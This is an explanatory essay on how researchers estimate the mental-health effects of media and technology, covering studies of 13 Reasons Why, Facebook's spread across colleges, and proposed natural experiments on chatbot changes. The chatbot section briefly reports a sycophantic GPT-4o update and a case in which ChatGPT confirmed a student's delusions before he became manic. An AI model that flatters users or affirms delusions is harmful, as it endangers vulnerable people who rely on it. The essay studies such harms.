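On 31 March 2017 Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl who kills herself and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Suicide-prevention groups feared that vulnerable viewers would imitate her. Many people watched the series within weeks, so any effect on deaths should have appeared quickly.

American youth suicides were already rising before the release and also vary with the seasons, so simply comparing deaths before and after it would mislead. Researchers try to allow for this with an interrupted time series. They fit a statistical model to the months before an event, use it to forecast the months after, and subtract the forecast from the observed figures. The forecast stands in for what would have happened without the event, so any error in it carries over into the estimated effect.

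Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, found that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was 29% higher in April 2017 than expected from the earlier trend and the season (95% interval 9% to 53%). They estimated 195 extra suicides in this age group between April and December. Homicides, which the series should not have affected, showed no significant change. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used data going back to 1999 and found 94 extra suicides among people aged 10 to 19 from April to June, a rise of 13%. Neither team found a significant rise among older people.

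In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, Romer (2020) used the same monthly rates and concluded that it was difficult to blame the series.

| | Bridge and colleagues | Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | Romer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 10–17 | 10–19 | 10–17 |
| Boys | Up 35% in April | Up 12% from April to June | Up in April, but no more than in March |
| Girls | Up 15% in April, not significant | Up 22% from April to June | Up slightly in April, not significant |
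| Later months | 137 extra deaths from May to December | Not tested after June | No significant rise over the three months after release |

### Why the same deaths supported different conclusions

About 1,350 people aged 10 to 17 died by suicide from April to December 2017, while Bridge and colleagues' model had forecast about 1,150. If the forecast was about 15% too low, there were no excess deaths. Romer argued that it was too low because the model missed an accelerating rise among boys. The suicide rate among males aged 15 to 19 did rise by 20% between 2016 and 2017, but the 2017 figure includes the nine months after the series was released, so the series could have caused some of that increase. Romer also estimated the trend from all 60 months of data, including those nine, so he could have mistaken a lasting effect of the series for part of the trend.

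Bridge and colleagues' 95% interval for the extra deaths, 168 to 222, understates this uncertainty. It matches the interval for a simple count of 195 events, but 195 is the difference between a count and a forecast. Chance alone could move a count of 1,350 by about 70 in either direction, and the forecast has its own error.

The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret the March figures, because suicides among boys also rose that month, when the series was available only on the last day. In *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge and colleagues replied that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout March. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that a trailer was unlikely to have as large an effect as the series, and that Google searches about suicide had not risen noticeably until April. He also cited Twitter data from Niederkrotenthaler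 and colleagues, but those data begin on 1 April, so they can't show that Twitter was quiet in March.

Romer later analysed weekly deaths from 2013 to 2018. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings* reports that the apparent effect disappeared once he accounted for seasonal changes and other factors. Adolescent suicides tend to follow the school year and drop in the summer. The homicide comparison could not have revealed this problem, because school pressure might affect suicides but not homicides.

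The evidence that the series increased deaths is therefore weak, especially for boys, but there is better evidence that it increased self-harm. Felton (2023), in *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*, estimated that girls aged 10 to 19 made 10,460 emergency room visits for self-harm in April 2017, about 1,300 (14%) more than forecast. He found no such spike among boys, which fits the original concern that girls would identify with the main character. These visits are also far more common than suicides, so chance affects their count proportionally less. Girls aged 10 to 17 die by suicide roughly 40 times a month, and chance typically moves a count that small by about 16%, but a count of 9,000 by only about 1%. Felton's counts come from a sample of hospitals, which adds some error.

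Felton also describes a cautionary test of interrupted time series. Researchers applied the method to data from a randomised experiment on health insurance in Oregon, which had already given them a reliable answer. The method produced large, statistically significant effects in the wrong direction.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Netflix released the series everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group of American teenagers without access to it. But Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges gradually over the next two and a half years. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join, so everyone at a college gained access at the same time, while students elsewhere had to wait.

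Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a survey of students' health. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that had not. They measured changes because Facebook reached selective colleges first, and students there already had worse mental health. They compared those changes across colleges because students' mental health might have been getting worse everywhere.

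In this invented example, one college gets Facebook between two surveys and the other is still waiting for it:

| Share of students with depression | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that gets Facebook | 25% | 30% | +5 pp |
| College still waiting | 20% | 23% | +3 pp |
| Gap between them | 5 pp | 7 pp | +2 pp |

The estimated effect is (30 − 25) − (23 − 20) = 2 percentage points. Subtracting each college's first survey result removes fixed differences between the colleges, and subtracting the waiting college's change removes whatever affected both equally.

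This works only if depression would have changed by the same number of percentage points at both colleges without Facebook. No one can directly check this assumption, called parallel trends. Depression rose by 15% at the waiting college, from 20% to 23%. If it would have risen by the same proportion at the other college without Facebook, it would have gone from 25% to 28.75%, and Facebook's effect would be only 1.25 percentage points.

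Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They calculated that this was equivalent to the share of students with depression rising by about two percentage points, from 25%. Students were also more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The estimate covers everyone at a college, including the roughly 15% who never joined, some of whom may have felt left out. The researchers think Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers.

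Before Facebook arrived, the groups of colleges showed no clear sign of diverging. But Eckles (2023), who once worked for Facebook, points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that the study relies heavily on comparing places like Harvard with community colleges. The first group to get Facebook already differed from the last by about as much as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant, although its margin of error still includes the original figure. Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping this group could make the effect look too small because its students had used the site longest. They had also compared students at the same college who had different lengths of access, which avoids comparing Harvard with a community college.

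Even a perfect estimate of Facebook's effect, or of the Netflix series', would leave open whether anyone's judgement had been impaired.

### Chatbot events that could serve as natural experiments

Chatbot companies and governments have abruptly changed what millions of users can talk to. Each kind of change offers a different comparison.

| Event | Comparison | Outcome data needed | Main threat |
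|---|---|---|---|
| The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal | ChatGPT users before, during and after, against users of other chatbots | Daily emergency visits, linked to chatbot use | It lasted only days |
| The retirement of GPT-4o | People who relied on GPT-4o against users of other models, before and after | Health records linked to accounts, with consent | Losing the model was distressing in itself |
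| Service outages | Hours without the chatbot against the same hours in other weeks | Crisis calls and emergency arrivals, by the hour | Users wait or switch to another chatbot |
| National blocks | The blocked country against similar countries, before and after | Weekly hospital and death records | Users get round the block |
| Age limits | People just under the limit against people just over it, before and after | Monthly records by exact age | Teenagers lie about their age or change apps |

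The April 2025 update looks the most promising because OpenAI both introduced and withdrew it. If psychiatric emergencies rose after the update and fell after its withdrawal, few other explanations would fit both changes. But the Danish student whose delusions ChatGPT confirmed became manic over eight weeks, so the few days the update was live may be too short to show an effect. At the rates in Bridge and colleagues' data, only about 400 Americans aged 10 to 64 die by suicide in any four days. Even if researchers could forecast that number perfectly, suicides would have to rise by about 14% for them to have a good chance of detecting the change. If one in five of those people used ChatGPT, the update would have to raise users' risk by about 70% to produce that rise.

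GPT-4o's retirement lasted longer but is harder to interpret. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, brought it back for paying users after protests, and ended access for outside developers in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed posts in which users mourned it as a friend. A rise in crises after August could therefore mean that GPT-4o had been protecting people, or that losing it hurt them, as stopping a drug can hurt a patient even when the drug was also doing harm. If researchers waited for the grief to pass, other changes could affect the results. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, studied only the first 48 hours because OpenAI kept altering the replacement model without announcing it.

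Users don't choose when outages happen, which is an advantage. But an outage of a few hours can at most show the immediate effect of losing access, not the effect of months of conversation. Outages may also be more common when demand is high, so they need to be compared with similarly busy hours.

Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 shows how users can undermine a national ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output in Italy fell sharply but briefly, as people found ways round the block. A later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), compared programmers in Italy with those in other countries and repeated the test on a week in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. An "effect" in that week would have suggested a flaw in the comparison, and health researchers could use the same check.

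Age limits allow a narrower comparison. Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Researchers could compare how emergency visits changed after that date among 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds. Turning 18 changes other things, such as whether people are still at school, but comparing the changes removes those differences if they stay constant from year to year.

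Companies could also create better comparisons by introducing features in some countries before others. The petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used that delay to show that access to the tool changed the writing in petitions but not their outcomes.

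### What studies of chatbot changes have found

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far of what happens when people lose a chatbot or it changes. It covers 30 disruptions on 19 platforms, including GPT-4o's removal and Character.AI's age limit, and analyses Reddit posts as an interrupted time series. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions. The increases in stress, grief and suicidal expression were larger when a change removed or restricted the features that sustained people's relationships with the chatbot.

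These results don't show how common such distress is when platforms change. Do and colleagues included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly to it, unless users had lost access completely. They therefore chose many of the events partly by their outcome. Their measures also come from what people write, which may not reflect how much danger those people are in.

The mix of people posting can change too. After the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). These figures imply that total posts roughly tripled, from about 3,100 to 9,700. Some of the increase may have come from distressed users who had previously posted little, rather than from regular posters whose health got worse. Still, in many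 of these posts users blamed the changes to Replika, and a later update did not produce the same rise in negative posts.

All this evidence concerns the harm of taking a companion away, so it doesn't show whether having one was good or bad for people.

### Comparing people with themselves

Without a suitable event, researchers usually compare users with non-users and adjust for the differences they have measured. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed survey data from American adults as if the data came from a trial. They found no association between using AI and later depressive symptoms, but could not exclude harm to vulnerable people.

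A self-controlled design instead compares each person's periods of heavy use with their own periods of light use. Suppose researchers have chatbot records for 300 people who each made one emergency visit for self-harm over 50 weeks. Each person used a chatbot heavily for 10 of those weeks and lightly for the other 40. If use made no difference, about 60 of the 300 visits should fall in the heavy weeks. If 100 do, there were 100 visits in 3,000 person-weeks of heavy use and 200 in 12,000 person-weeks of light use, so the rate was twice as high in the heavy weeks.

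Genes, childhood and long-standing illness can't explain that ratio, because the method compares each person only with themselves. But a breakup or the start of mania could cause both heavy use and a hospital visit. The comparison of heavy and light users in the four-week ChatGPT trial had the same problem. Researchers can check whether visits were already rising in the week before heavy use began, which would suggest that the crisis came first. They could also look at periods when an outage forced people to use the chatbot less, since users did not choose those. Studying suicide requires a modified version of the method, because a death ends the record. Researchers could compare a person's chatbot use in the week before death with their use in earlier weeks.

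### Randomising safeguards

The companies could avoid most of these problems by running experiments on their own safeguards. A firm may not want to withhold help from a random group. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives the example of a business that wants to know what its call centre is worth but won't block customers from calling it. But a chatbot company could keep its existing protections for everyone and randomise who gets a new one first. It might test a version of its chatbot that stops elaborating on a user's delusions and suggests calling a friend.

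The company would have to choose carefully which outcome to measure. If the new version responds to every mention of suicide with a helpline number, some users may stop mentioning it, so signs of crisis in the chat logs could fall even if nobody was safer. Hospital visits and deaths don't have this weakness, but they are rare, so the experiment would have to be very large.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

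n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the safeguard. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At the global suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, a safeguard that prevented one suicide in ten would lower the risk from 0.00009 to 0.000081. The formula gives about 16.6 million people per group, or 33 million in total, followed for a year. About 1,490 people would die by suicide in the group without the safeguard and 1,340 in the group with it.

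OpenAI has more than enough users for that, but a real safeguard would reach only some of the people at risk. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 1.9% of chats involve emotional engagement. If only one in ten of the people who would die raised the subject with the chatbot, and the safeguard prevented a tenth of the deaths among them, total deaths would fall by 1%. Each group would then need about 1.7 billion people.

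Randomising only users whose messages already show signs of danger would be more practical. If their risk of suicide were 100 times the average (a hypothetical figure), about 166,000 people per group would be enough to detect a 10% reduction. OpenAI's statistics imply that more than a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. To find out which participants had died, the company would have to match accounts to death records, with users' consent and outside supervision, because an inactive account may only mean that someone has switched to another chatbot.
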